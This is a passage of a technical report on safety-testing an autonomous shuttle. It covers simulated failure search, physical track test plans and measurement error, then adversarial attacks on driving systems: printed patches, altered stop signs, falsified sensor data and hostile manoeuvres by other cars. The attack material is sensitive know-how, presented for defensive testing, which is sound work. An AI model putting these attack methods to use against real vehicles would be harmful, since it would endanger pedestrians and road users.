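| 1 m/s | 16 m | 10° | 10 m | −1.0 m | +5.0 m | Detector failure |
| 1 m/s | 8 m | 45° | 7.5 m | −1.5 m | −1.5 m | Unavoidable at this speed |
| 3 m/s | 16 m | 10° | Never | +6.4 m | +7.3 m | Lucky pass |

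When she comes into view at 8 m, even the perfect detector only reduces the impact speed from about 14 km/h to about 12 km/h, so retraining the network on this case would achieve almost nothing. The case still matters because a real pedestrian would be hurt, but it belongs to requirement R4, under which the shuttle must slow down where a parked vehicle hides people for too long. If the search does not separate such cases, it will tend to fill its results with them, because the easiest way to produce a bad score is to have a pedestrian appear at the last moment.

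The test with the running pedestrian shows the opposite error. The detector never reports her and the shuttle does not brake, but she is out of its path after 1.2 seconds, while the shuttle is still 7.9 m away. The run scores higher than the genuine pass in the first row. Li and colleagues (2025) call this a false acceptance and use a merge to show how common it can be. If two vehicles approach the merging point at the same speed, and could collide anywhere within 5 m either side of it, they can collide only when their distances from it differ by 10 m or less. In every other case, even a car that ignores all other traffic passes. Li and colleagues recommend counting a pass only if the vehicle would have failed without changing its speed. The engineers can check this for the shuttle by repeating the run with the detector switched off.

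### Covering arrays and falsification

Searching step by step works for parameters whose values have a natural order, such as the sun's height, but less well for those without one, such as clothing colour or type of van. For these, testers use a covering array, a short list of test cases that includes every combination of values for any two parameters at least once. Stronger arrays cover every combination for any three or more parameters.

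Tuncali and colleagues' scenario shows how much this can reduce the number of tests. A car drives down a one-way street between parked vehicles, and a pedestrian steps out between two of them, crosses, and turns back. Thirteen of the parameters were discrete: the colours and models of five vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and whether there was fog. The other three were the positions of two vehicles and the pedestrian's walking speed, and the team first divided each of these into four values. This gives about 31 billion possible combinations, but 47 test cases covered all 2,562 different pairs of values.

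The team then took the most promising of the 47 cases, kept the colours and models fixed, and used an optimiser to search for positions and walking speeds that gave a negative score. This method is called falsification. In one case from the array, the network had failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered around it in time, so a pass or fail result alone would have shown nothing wrong. With slightly different positions and walking speed, the same missed detection led to a rear-end collision.

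The experiment compared random testing, a covering array followed by random testing, and a covering array followed by simulated annealing. Each method had 20 trials of 200 simulations. The car's controller was so simple that failures were easy to find, so the team looked for scores as close to zero as possible. Such scores represent near misses and very gentle collisions, which mark the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour and are more likely to be avoidable. The covering array followed by simulated annealing came closest to zero on average, and random testing alone did worst. The comparison covered only one scenario and a car that used only a camera, and it does not show which method would find the most failures.

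### Are the failures realistic?

An optimiser that controls the other road users can produce a collision by driving them into the car. Li and colleagues gathered evidence in a 2025 paper that this often happens. Of 192 accidents found by one tool, AV-Fuzzer, 151 were attributed to the other vehicles in a manual check. So were all 1,109 accidents found by a method that placed vehicles at random and moved them at constant speed. Critics can reasonably object that testers learn little about the system under test from such results.

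A virtual test plan can restrict its search to cases with a safe way out, as Li and colleagues did in their 2024 tests of the autopilots Apollo and Autoware and those built into the simulators Carla and LGSVL. They first worked out how quickly each autopilot could accelerate and brake. Apollo, for example, needs between 5 and 6 seconds to clear a 24 m wide crossing from a standstill. In that time, a car approaching at 80 km/h covers between 111 and 133 m. If the other car is nearer than this, Apollo can wait, so the case always has a safe solution. The team tested distances in steps of 40 m, then used finer steps wherever the autopilot switched from waiting to going.

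They found defects in 3,962 of 14,506 cases, or 27 per cent. The defects included collisions, software crashes and traffic violations such as stopping inside a junction. Crossings with a yield sign had the highest rate, with defects in half of the cases there. The team chose cases near the point where the decision is hardest, so the 27 per cent figure does not estimate how often these autopilots would fail in traffic. They also acknowledged that manufacturers may build commercial autopilots with more care. The result does show that a search can find many failures without using cases in which a collision is inevitable.

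Their restriction is too narrow for the shuttle in one respect, because they assume that other road users obey the traffic rules. They don't count a collision with a driver who runs a stop sign as a failure of the autopilot. But a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may also be breaking the rules, and the safety plan exists partly to protect her. The search should exclude a case only if the shuttle physically could not have avoided the collision or if the case lies outside the ODD, regardless of who was legally at fault. However, the comparison used to test whether a collision was avoidable pairs the perfect detector with a program that only brakes, so the engineers would wrongly discard a collision that the shuttle could have avoided by steering.

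Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, takes likelihood into account without excluding anything. At each moment of the run, the search chooses a disturbance, such as a change in the pedestrian's pace or noise in the camera image, and a probability model supplies its likelihood. Among all the sequences that end in failure, the search looks for the likeliest:

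maximise ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₜ, provided that the run ends in failure.

Each *p* is the probability of one disturbance, given those before it. Suppose the shuttle fails if the pedestrian suddenly sprints back into its path, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. It also fails if she hesitates (1 in 10) and glare then hides her for a second (1 in 100). The first path scores ln(0.0001) = −9.2 and the second −2.3 − 4.6 = −6.9, so the search ranks the second path higher. Engineers therefore learn about the more likely failure, which they have reason to fix first.

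The result depends on how accurate the probability model is. If its designers underestimate how often glare occurs, the search will pass over the more important failure. The probability of the most likely failure path is also lower than the system's total probability of failure, because other paths lead to failure too.

### Generating the scenarios

All these methods vary a scenario that somebody has already written, and writing enough scenarios by hand takes a long time. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels that the German research project PEGASUS introduced to organise this work. The levels go from a description in ordinary language, through a formal statement of the conditions and a set of parameter ranges, to a test case that a simulator can run.

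Their program, RoadLogic, automates the later steps. An engineer might specify that a car starts 10 to 20 m behind another in the same lane, passes it on the left, and ends 5 to 10 m ahead in the original lane. A logic solver finds a sequence of manoeuvres that fits this description, and a motion planner turns it into realistic movements. A separate monitor then checks the finished simulation against the description, so the engineer can discard any run that does not match. This makes it much easier to produce variants that match the description, but RoadLogic does not look for failures. Its planner steers the simulated cars away from collisions, so an applicant would still have to search the variants for dangerous ones.

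Hodge and colleagues used language models to search directly for failures. They tested a simulated robot that had learned by trial and error to visit numbered floor tiles in order while avoiding obstacles. One language model wrote layouts, a second criticised them, and a simulator ran the revised versions. The program then prompted for variations on the layouts that had caused trouble, or for new ones. The team compared 512 layouts from this process with 512 from each of two random generators, running every layout 50 times. The robot completed its task in 82 and 80 per cent of runs on the two sets of random layouts, but it succeeded less often and hit more obstacles on the language-model layouts.

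Part of this advantage may come from the number of obstacles and tiles. The model usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the instructions allowed, while the random generators used the whole range. More obstacles and tiles generally make the task harder, so a fairer comparison would include random layouts with the same numbers. The model's layouts were also less varied, with obstacles mostly along the eight main compass directions. Hodge and colleagues recommend using the model to supplement random generation.

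Some layouts contained more than 10 obstacles, despite the instructions. The team suggests catching these with a check in ordinary software. Such a check is essential for certification because test results from outside the ODD neither support nor refute a claim about behaviour inside it. The layouts' written descriptions may be more useful than the higher failure rate. Two of the three worst layouts had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point, which engineers could add to a safety plan as a new cause of a hazard.

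### When the search finds nothing

What a search that finds no failures shows depends on the method. Random testing gives the clearest guarantee. By the formula for accident-free driving, 3,000 independent runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that less than one-thousandth of the parameter combinations in the ranges searched would fail. This is not the chance of failure on the road, because drawing the sun's height evenly between 0 and 60° does not reproduce how often each height occurs.

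A system that passes every test in a covering array has passed at least one test with every pair of listed values. The tests may include a low sun with dark clothing, dark clothing on a wet road, and a low sun on a wet road, but never all three together. The system may fail on that untested combination, or at a value between two listed ones. Tuncali and colleagues cite studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find over 90 per cent of software failures. Those studies are less reassuring for a neural network, which can react to a combination of many small details in an image.

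Falsification and adaptive stress testing offer no guarantees within a limited budget. They are better at finding failures than at showing that none exist, because the search concentrates on a few regions and may leave the rest almost untested. If adaptive stress testing finds a failure, it may still have missed a more likely one.

An applicant can't show that a system passes the easier cases by testing only the hardest ones. In one set of 2024 tests, Apollo was waiting to merge from a standstill while another car approached from 90 m away. When the next vehicle on the main road was 5 to 30 m beyond the merge, Apollo merged safely. When that vehicle was 35 to 85 m beyond it, Apollo waited, which was also safe. When Apollo had the most room, with 90 m or more of clear road ahead, it pulled out and hit the approaching car. All eight of its merging accidents happened this way.

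A successful manoeuvre also does not show that the vehicle could complete the second half if it started there. Braking from 20 m/s, Apollo slowed to 15 m/s and then needed another 20.4 m to stop. When it began braking at 15 m/s, it needed 31.7 m, because its braking force takes time to build up. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots for these two kinds of consistency and found that most lacked them. An applicant who wants to rely on either kind should therefore test for it first, by running some of the easier cases and some that start partway through a manoeuvre.

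Covering road layouts is separate from covering the events that happen on them. The ten maps supplied with the Carla simulator contain only two roundabouts, so a car on random routes would rarely meet one, however many miles it drove. The shuttle has a fixed route, so its engineers can list every parking bay and run the search at each.

Engineers can also test the search itself by planting a weakness for it to find. One engineer alters a copy of the detector so that it ignores people in dark clothing when the sun is between 8 and 10° above the horizon, and a colleague who does not know about the change runs the search as planned. If 10,000 runs fail to expose the planted weakness, then finding no failures in the real detector is poor evidence that it has none. If the runs do expose it, the assessor has some reason to think the search would also have found a natural weakness of similar size.

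## How does a physical test plan choose and run its tests?

The shuttle's engineers can simulate 10,000 runs cheaply, but they may have time and money for only a few hundred on a track. In the physical test plan, they choose which simulated cases to repeat, decide how much of the equipment must be real for each, and set the rules for judging the results. The plan described here is an example.

### From simulated parts to real ones

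Engineers usually replace the simulated parts of a test with real ones a few at a time, so when a new fault appears, they have some idea where to look for the cause.

| Stage | What becomes real | Faults it can first reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software, in a simulated world | Wrong decisions, programming errors |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The control computer, with simulated inputs | Late outputs, lost messages, an overloaded processor |
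| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The vehicle, on an empty track among virtual traffic | Weak or delayed braking, poor grip |
| Closed track | The light, the road and physical obstacles, as the sensors receive them | Sensor noise, glare, reflections, effects of contact |
| Supervised operation | The other road users | Behaviour that nobody put in a scenario |

For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies, eight of whom described testing in stages like these. They did not always follow the order, and went back to earlier stages when the software or the scenarios changed.

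In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the shuttle's own computer receives simulated camera images and sends its commands to simulated brakes. If the detector takes 0.2 seconds longer on this computer than on the engineers' workstations, the shuttle travels another 1.4 m before it brakes, which uses up almost all of the 1.5 m margin. Even a correct command can be unsafe if it arrives late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also lists sensor drift and insufficient braking among the faults that can make an acceptable command unsafe.

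In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real shuttle drives on asphalt and brakes for a simulated pedestrian. There is no physical pedestrian to hit, so the team can try dangerous cases early. But software inserts the pedestrian into the sensor data, so the test shows little about whether the camera would detect a real one. To test detection, the team needs a dummy on a closed track. The dummy also lets the team study contact, such as whether the shuttle registers a light bump and stays still afterwards.

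Test dummies do not behave like people. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado et al., 2022) describes tests at a French proving ground of a car that anticipates other people's movements. The cyclist dummy rode straight on, so the car had nothing to predict. Supervised driving on public roads exposes the car to real behaviour, but testers cannot deliberately stage dangerous cases there.

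The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) suggests testing aircraft software in stages, starting with a simulated aircraft, then moving to a small drone, then to a complex stand-in such as the X-62A, a modified fighter jet, and finally to the intended aircraft. It warns that a stand-in may differ so much from the intended aircraft that some results don't carry over.

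### Matching each case to a test bench

The equipment for running a test case is called a test bench, and the term covers everything from a rack of computers to an instrumented car. The name of a stage says little about what a particular bench can do, since two hardware-in-the-loop benches may contain very different models of the vehicle. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, therefore assign each case to a configuration, meaning a specific combination of parts and settings. Each part is real, simulated or emulated. Emulated parts are physical substitutes, such as a balloon car or a sprinkler for rain. Their method has eight steps:

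1. Find the benches that can operate the system under test.
2. Estimate the conditions that each part must represent in this case, and rule out the parts that are not valid for them.
3. Combine the remaining parts into configurations, allowing for errors that arise from connecting them.
4. Work out the cost of each configuration.
5. Select the cheapest.
6. Run the test.
7. Check whether any part left the range in which it is valid.
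8. If one did, correct the estimate and return to step 2.

The paper illustrates this with invented numbers. A car is driving itself along a motorway at 120 km/h when another car overtakes and cuts in 20 m ahead. The team wants to test the real control unit, so it cannot use a software-only bench and must choose between two hardware-in-the-loop configurations and a test vehicle, with relative costs of 3, 4 and 8. It starts with the cheapest, which uses a simple model of the car's motion that is valid up to 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, because the experts expect the car to stay in its lane and brake gently. In the test, the car changes lanes sharply and reaches 3.5 m/s². This is outside the model's valid range, so the team discards the result, whether it was a pass or a failure, and repeats the test with the more expensive model, which is valid up to 8 m/s². The discarded run is still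 worth noting in the plan because the experts had not expected the sharp lane change.

In this method, the team considers cost only after excluding every configuration that is not valid enough. An earlier proposal by Schuldt combined model quality, time and money in one weighted score, so a bench's low cost could make up for poor accuracy. Steimle and colleagues rightly reject this, because saving money does not make an invalid result usable. Their own method is weak in step 2, where experts still have to judge the range in which most simulated sensors and emulated objects are valid, because there is no accepted way to measure it.

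*Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) automates the comparison and describes test cases and benches in the same format. The format contains the conditions of the ODD and four ratings: safety, the complexity of test the bench can handle, and how faithfully it represents the surroundings and, separately, the system under test. The paper's example is a truck that reverses to a loading dock while a fixed camera checks that the area behind it is clear. The program rejected the Carla simulator for a test case with a low sun at angles likely to cause glare, and accepted a physical rig with a scale-model truck.

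The researchers had already judged that Carla handles glare badly and written this into its ratings, so the program did not discover it. The program also checks only that a required number does not exceed the bench's stated maximum, so a bench rated for 40 °C would appear suitable for a test at −20 °C. Skoglund and colleagues acknowledge this problem with ranges that have both a minimum and a maximum. They developed the method within SUNRISE, an EU project. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, the project's own assessment method includes allocating scenarios to virtual, hybrid and physical tests.

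They also recommend repeating a test on a more reliable bench when its conditions are near the edge of the range in which the first bench has been validated, regardless of how close the result is to the pass limit. For example, if the shuttle stopped with 5 m to spare in simulated rain heavier than any the simulator's developers had checked, the test would still need repeating.

The shuttle's safety plan already calls for braking measurements on the finished vehicle. Cases with a low sun go to the track regardless of the simulator results. The track may also be unsuitable for some cases. In the French shuttle trial that Régnier and colleagues describe, the track offered few right-of-way situations and little room for changing lanes, so a team would have to do more of its right-of-way and lane-change tests elsewhere.

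### Four groups of cases

It is tempting to spend all the track time on the failures from the virtual search. Those runs show which failures are real and which are false alarms, but they cannot reveal false confidence, in which the shuttle passes in simulation and fails on the track. Suppose the simulator leaves out the glare that a low sun causes inside the camera lens. The cases with the worst glare may then score +3 m in simulation, and a team that repeats only failures will never run them. The plan therefore needs four groups. For the shuttle, they might contain 60 cases:

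- **Predicted failures (10 cases).** The engineers confirm these before they redesign anything.
- **Cases near the pass limit (10).** With simulated scores between −0.5 and +0.5 m, even a small error in the simulator can change the verdict.
- **Predicted passes (20).** The engineers choose clear passes in conditions where they have reason to distrust the simulator, such as low sun or wet asphalt.
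- **Random cases (20).** A computer draws these from the full parameter ranges, regardless of their simulated scores.

Cases near the limit can reveal small errors in the simulator. Only the predicted passes and the random cases can reveal that it is badly wrong about a case it scores as safe. Neither group can replace the other, because engineers choose predicted passes based on weaknesses they already suspect, while random cases can reveal weaknesses nobody thought of.

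Twenty random cases are still a small sample, so even if none of them passes in simulation and then fails on the track, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 14 per cent of the cases in the ranges would do so. If the safety review before testing forbids one of the random cases, the engineers should record it as untested, because replacing it with an easier case would make the results look too good.

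Random cases also make it harder to tune a vehicle to the test. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues warn that manufacturers can optimise their systems for track scenarios that are known in advance and vary little. The engineers should therefore draw the cases after freezing the software. An assessor may add cases as spot checks.

### Writing down the rules

One of the shuttle's predicted failures is the pedestrian in low sun, for whom the simulated shuttle stopped only 0.5 m short. The entries for repeating this case on a track might be:

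| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Shuttle at 25 km/h; pedestrian walks at 1 m/s and comes into view 16 m ahead; sun 10° above the horizon, facing the camera |
| Configuration | Same software as in simulation; laser scanner records but does not brake |
| Instruments | Satellite receivers on shuttle and dummy; error in the gap 0.3 m at 95 per cent confidence; one clock for all recordings |
| Dummy | Adult size, moving legs, clothing as in the simulated case |
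| Weather limits | Dry road, clear sky, sun between 9 and 11° |
| Repetitions | 10 valid runs |
| Tolerances | Dummy's speed within 0.1 m/s; comes into view within 0.35 m of the intended point |
| Grounds for discarding a run | Dummy or weather outside the limits; failure of a measuring instrument |
| Test criterion | Shuttle stops at least 1.5 m short: pass at a reading of 1.8 m or more, fail below 1.2 m, otherwise inconclusive |

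The laser scanner must not trigger the brakes in these runs, because it could stop the shuttle and hide the detector's failure. The team can test the complete system separately with the scanner switched on.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calls for documented validation of proving-ground equipment, including dummies, the objects that hide them, and measuring instruments. A dummy needs to reproduce the cues that the vehicle responds to. The car that Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues tested used eye contact as a sign that a pedestrian was about to cross, so testing that function required a dummy that could turn its head.

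The tolerances are tight because small errors matter at this distance. If the dummy starts 0.1 seconds late, the shuttle is 0.7 m closer when the dummy comes into view, which makes the test harder than intended. The limit of 0.35 m allows an error of only 0.05 seconds. A difference of 0.05 seconds between the camera's clock and the positioning system's would also shift the recorded detection distance by 0.35 m, but it would not affect the final gap, which the instruments measure with the shuttle at rest.

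The weather limits determine how long the work takes. At a latitude of 45° around the equinox, the sun takes only 11 or 12 minutes to climb from 9 to 11°. If resetting the track takes four minutes, the team gets about three runs each morning and needs at least four clear mornings to complete ten. Stopping after three would be risky, because a shuttle that fails this case 30 per cent of the time has a 34 per cent chance of passing three runs in a row but only a 3 per cent chance of passing ten.

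Some failures may never recur, so the testers should record every run in full. One of the engineers Song and colleagues interviewed described critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under the same conditions, and nobody in the study had a general remedy. Before the first run, the testers should check that the logs are complete and that they know the true positions of the shuttle and the dummy.

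Before testing, the engineers must also decide what justifies discarding a run, or they will be tempted to find a reason to discard every failure. They may discard a run if the test equipment malfunctioned, but not if the shuttle did. If the shuttle's software crashes halfway through, the run counts as a failure because the same could happen in service. If the shuttle slows below the test speed of 25 km/h before the dummy appears, the run still counts as long as the shuttle's own software slowed it. The engineers keep discarded runs in the record, with the reason for each.

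### Measurement error in the verdict

In one run, the instruments show that the shuttle stopped 1.6 m short of the dummy. The requirement is at least 1.5 m, so the measured safety score is +0.1 m. But the measurement has an error of up to 0.3 m either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.9 m. The true score could then be anywhere from −0.2 to +0.4 m, so this reading is not enough to tell whether the shuttle met the requirement.

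The 0.3 m comes from the two satellite receivers. Each has an error of 0.2 m at 95 per cent confidence, and if the errors are independent, they combine to

√(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28 m,

which the engineers round up. If the errors follow a bell curve and the engineers know nothing else about the gap, there is about a 25 per cent chance that the true gap was less than 1.5 m.

This is why the plan requires a reading of at least 1.8 m for a pass and treats readings from 1.2 m up to 1.8 m as inconclusive. A run with a true gap just under 1.5 m would then pass only about 2 per cent of the time. However, a good run with a true gap of 1.7 m would pass only about a quarter of the time.

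Better instruments solve most of this problem. With a measurement error of 0.05 m, the pass mark falls to 1.55 m, so the reading of 1.6 m passes. Even a tape measure would help here, because the shuttle is standing still and the dummy moves along a fixed line.

Repeating a test does not make up for poor measurements. The shuttle may stop in a slightly different place each time, so a second run cannot show where it stopped in the first. Averaging also does not remove an error that all the runs share. If someone enters the distance from the receiver to the front bumper incorrectly by 0.2 m, every measured gap will be off by 0.2 m. The testers can catch this by parking the shuttle at a known distance from the dummy before each session. They should also limit in advance how often they may repeat an inconclusive run, because a team that can repeat it until the reading reaches 1.8 m will eventually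 get a pass.

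## How are deliberate attacks tested in software and in the physical world?

The shuttle's track tests cover low sun, dark clothing and parked vans, but not deliberate attacks. Somebody could hang up a poster, or drive a car, in a way intended to make the shuttle fail. An attacker can also make a rare failure common. If a chance pattern of light and shadow hides a pedestrian once in 10,000 crossings, engineers can reasonably fix more common failures first. But someone who learns the pattern can print it and hang it beside the crossing, and the failure may then recur until somebody takes it down.

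Traffic data cannot show how often people will deliberately attack self-driving cars. In *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries*, Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues (2025) warn that once someone finds a manoeuvre that makes a self-driving car crash, people worldwide could copy it. The rate of attack could then rise from zero within days, even with no change to the cars or roads. To their knowledge, developers were not testing for malicious physical interactions.

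### Describing the attacker

Since testers have no figure for how often deliberate attacks occur, they write an attacker model, which states what the attacker knows, can access and wants, and what limits the attacker faces. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) assumes that an attacker has already broken into the software of a small test vehicle. This attacker knows everything about the vehicle's neural network and can alter data passing from the camera to the motors, but cannot tamper with the hardware and wants to avoid detection.

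The shuttle's plan might include three attackers:

| Attacker | Knows | Can touch | Wants | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a printer | Published detectors similar to the shuttle's | Posters, clothing and signs along the route | The shuttle to miss a pedestrian | No access to the shuttle |
| Driver of a nearby car | How the shuttle reacts | Only their own car | The shuttle to hit someone else | Obeys traffic law; avoids a crash of their own |
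| Intruder in the software | Everything, including the weights | Images and commands inside the shuttle | Control of the brakes | Cannot alter the hardware |

An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the network's weights and black-box if not. Because weights can leak, testers can be cautious by assuming the attacker knows more than a real one is likely to. However, if the shuttle fails only white-box tests, the engineers learn less about the danger it faces today than they would from a black-box failure.

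### Small changes to a digital image

The simplest attacks to test in software change an image slightly after the camera has taken it. If *x* is the original image and *δ* the change, the network receives

*x*′ = *x* + *δ*, where no pixel changes by more than *ε*.

The limit *ε* is called the attack budget. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and *ε* is 4, most people would not notice the change. The tester's program searches within this limit for the change that most increases the network's error. The result means little without the budget, because an attacker with no limit could replace the whole image.

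Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a test platform with 23 digital and 10 physical attacks, which testers can run against driving software, its hardware or a whole vehicle. On the shuttle, however, only the intruder could make such a change.

### Printed patches and altered signs

An attacker without access to the software has to put something in front of the camera, such as a printed patch or an altered sign. Many patterns that work in a digital image fail in the physical world. A patch that is 100 pixels wide at 10 m is 25 pixels wide at 40 m, so it covers one-sixteenth as many pixels and loses fine detail. An oblique view narrows the patch, sunlight and shadow change its colours, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. Distance, angle and lighting vary as the vehicle approaches, so a pattern that works in one frame may fail in the next.

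In physical tests, testers vary the conditions and report the results separately for each distance and angle. For the physical test in *Beyond Crash* (2026), the researchers allowed in advance for changes in brightness, contrast, scale and blur. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), researchers photographed altered signs from several distances and angles, but they had printed the signs on A4 paper. These were much smaller than real traffic signs, so the distances measured do not carry over directly to full-sized ones.

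Each attack test also needs a comparison run without the attack. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a pedestrian from a moving car with and without a patch. They used the same car, camera, person and road within the same period of the day, but still could not fully control the light or the relative positions. A third run with a random pattern of the same size is also useful. If the shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian as often beside a random poster as beside the attack pattern, ordinary advertisements may confuse it, and the engineers should add posters to the safety plan as a natural cause of missed detections.

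### Why a missed sign may not matter

An attack that often fools a detector may still not make a car run a stop sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed full-sized stop signs with published attack patterns and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m. They measured how often four detectors found each sign at each distance. They then fed these rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software, and ran it ten times at each speed from 25 to 35 mph. The attacks hid the signs from the detectors in up to 71.2 per cent of cases, but the car never ran a stop sign in conditions where it stopped correctly without an attack.

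Part of the explanation is that the 71.2 per cent is an average over nine ranges of distance. In the five ranges beyond 20 m, that detector never found the unaltered sign either. Averaged the same way, the unaltered sign would score about 66 per cent, so the attack added very little.

The car's tracking software also matters, because it keeps a sign in memory between frames. In one setting the team tested, the tracker drops a sign only after six misses in a row. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to brake, and the detector still found one of the attacked signs in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 m away. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in any given six frames is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million.

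As with the taxiing signs, missed detections are probably not independent, but the simulator dropped detections at random, which may have made the car look safer than it was. When the team redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance, violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. A vehicle that withstands earlier attacks may therefore fail against an attack designed for it.

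*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two worked every time, both on the stop-sign display of the same car model. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent when the original researchers tested their attacks on unfamiliar academic detectors.

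One probable reason is that three of the four models keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it, even if it disappears for a minute. This makes a real sign harder to hide and a false sign easier to plant. Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign with 90 per cent probability each time succeeds all 20 times in 12 per cent of approaches. A false sign with a 10 per cent chance of detection each time is detected at least once in 88 per cent of approaches.

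These results are only partly reassuring. The team drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons and recorded which sign the car displayed, but did not test whether it would brake. They tried each combination only three times, which is too few to rule out an attack that works some of the time. They also built the attacks using public detectors, and an attacker who knew a car's own software might do better.

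### Testing the whole vehicle

According to *AD²* (2026), most earlier research tested one module at a time and so could not show how an error spreads through a driving system. Showing this requires a closed-loop test, in which each action of the vehicle changes its next sensor input. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports such tests on Alpamayo1, a driving model that produces written reasoning along with its planned path. Attacks on the path succeeded in 72 per cent of cases, and in 48 per cent for a later version. In runs that were already unsafe without an attack, the attack tended to make the failure happen sooner, which a simple count of failures would not show.

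In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) also included the safeguards around the driving software in their tests. The software was OpenPilot, which steers a car within its lane and follows the vehicle ahead while a driver supervises. In simulation, the car drove at 50 mph toward slower traffic in six scenarios, from two starting distances. The team gave OpenPilot a false distance to the car ahead, a false road curvature, or both. They ran each combination of scenario, starting distance and attack ten times, for a total of 360 runs.

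Without safeguards, every run ended in an accident. The team then repeated the runs with different safeguards and measured the share of accidents each one prevented:

| Safeguard | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the falsified data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 s | 40% | 48% | 69% |
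| Driver, limits on commands, and independent emergency braking | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The first column supports giving the shuttle a separate laser scanner, since the braking function prevented about five times as many accidents when it had its own sensor. The last column shows why testers should examine safeguards together. The driver alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents, but adding two more safeguards reduced the share to 52 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to emergency braking, which had priority over the driver and could interrupt steering that would have kept the car in its lane.

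The team altered the network's output directly, by amounts that earlier researchers had achieved with real patches, rather than showing a patch to a camera. The tests therefore measured what happens if a patch works, but not how often one would. OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, and 10 of those crashes happened when the car ahead suddenly stopped, so some of the accidents in the attacked runs would have happened anyway.

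### Hostile manoeuvres

An attacker can also use an ordinary car. *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) presents Acero, a program that searches for manoeuvres that make a self-driving car crash. The attacker knows the self-driving car's software, can see the car's speed and position, and wants it to hit something other than the attacker's car. Acero uses the kind of score-guided search described earlier for natural failures, with seven safety requirements drawn from American federal standards.

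Like that search, Acero rules out collisions in which another vehicle simply drives into the car under test, but for a different reason. It assumes the attacker wants to be able to deny any bad intent, so its seven constraints require the attacker's car to avoid collisions and obey traffic rules. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out attackers who are willing to break the law or damage their own car.

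In simulation, Acero found 219 successful attacks on OpenPilot and 122 on Autoware, another open-source driving program. Many were variations of each other, and the team grouped them into 28 distinct attacks. The attacked car hit something in 73.3 per cent of the 341 cases. In one, the attacker's car briefly blocked the view of a bend, and OpenPilot, which uses only a few past images, drove straight on into a wall. A delivery van could block the same view by accident, so this failure also belongs in an ordinary safety plan. Celik and colleagues list track tests of such manoeuvres as future work.

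### What a statistical certificate can promise

The tests so far look for individual failures. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PROSAC*, propose a way to certify that a specified attack succeeds on no more than a small share of images. They define a classifier's adversarial risk as the probability that it labels an original image correctly and the attacked version wrongly. The attacker can adjust settings such as the number of search steps, so they use *R*\*, the highest risk over all permitted settings.

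The definition of a safe model has two parameters. The first, *α*, is the highest acceptable risk. The second, *ζ*, is the highest acceptable probability of certifying a model whose true risk is above *α*:

P(certify the model | *R*\* > *α*) ≤ *ζ*.

The test starts by assuming that the model is unsafe:

1. Collect *n* calibration images that played no part in training, drawn independently from the population of interest.
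2. Attack every image with one group of settings and record the share of successes, *R̂*.
3. Calculate a p-value, an upper limit on the chance of so few successes if the true risk exceeded *α*.
4. Repeat for the other settings and keep the largest p-value.
5. Certify the model if this p-value is no greater than *ζ*.

For each group of settings, the p-value is the smaller of

exp(−*n* · *h*(*R̂*, *α*)) and e · P(Bin(*n*, *α*) ≤ ⌈*nR̂*⌉),

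where *h*(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)), and Bin(*n*, *α*) is the number of successes in *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *α*.

The experiments used 1,000 images, with *α* = 0.10 and *ζ* = 0.05. A model then passes if the most successful settings fool it on at most 80 images. The p-value is about 0.048 at 80 images and 0.063 at 81. Trying every setting takes a long time, so Feng and colleagues use an optimiser to look for the worst ones and apply a stricter limit than *ζ* to allow for its errors.

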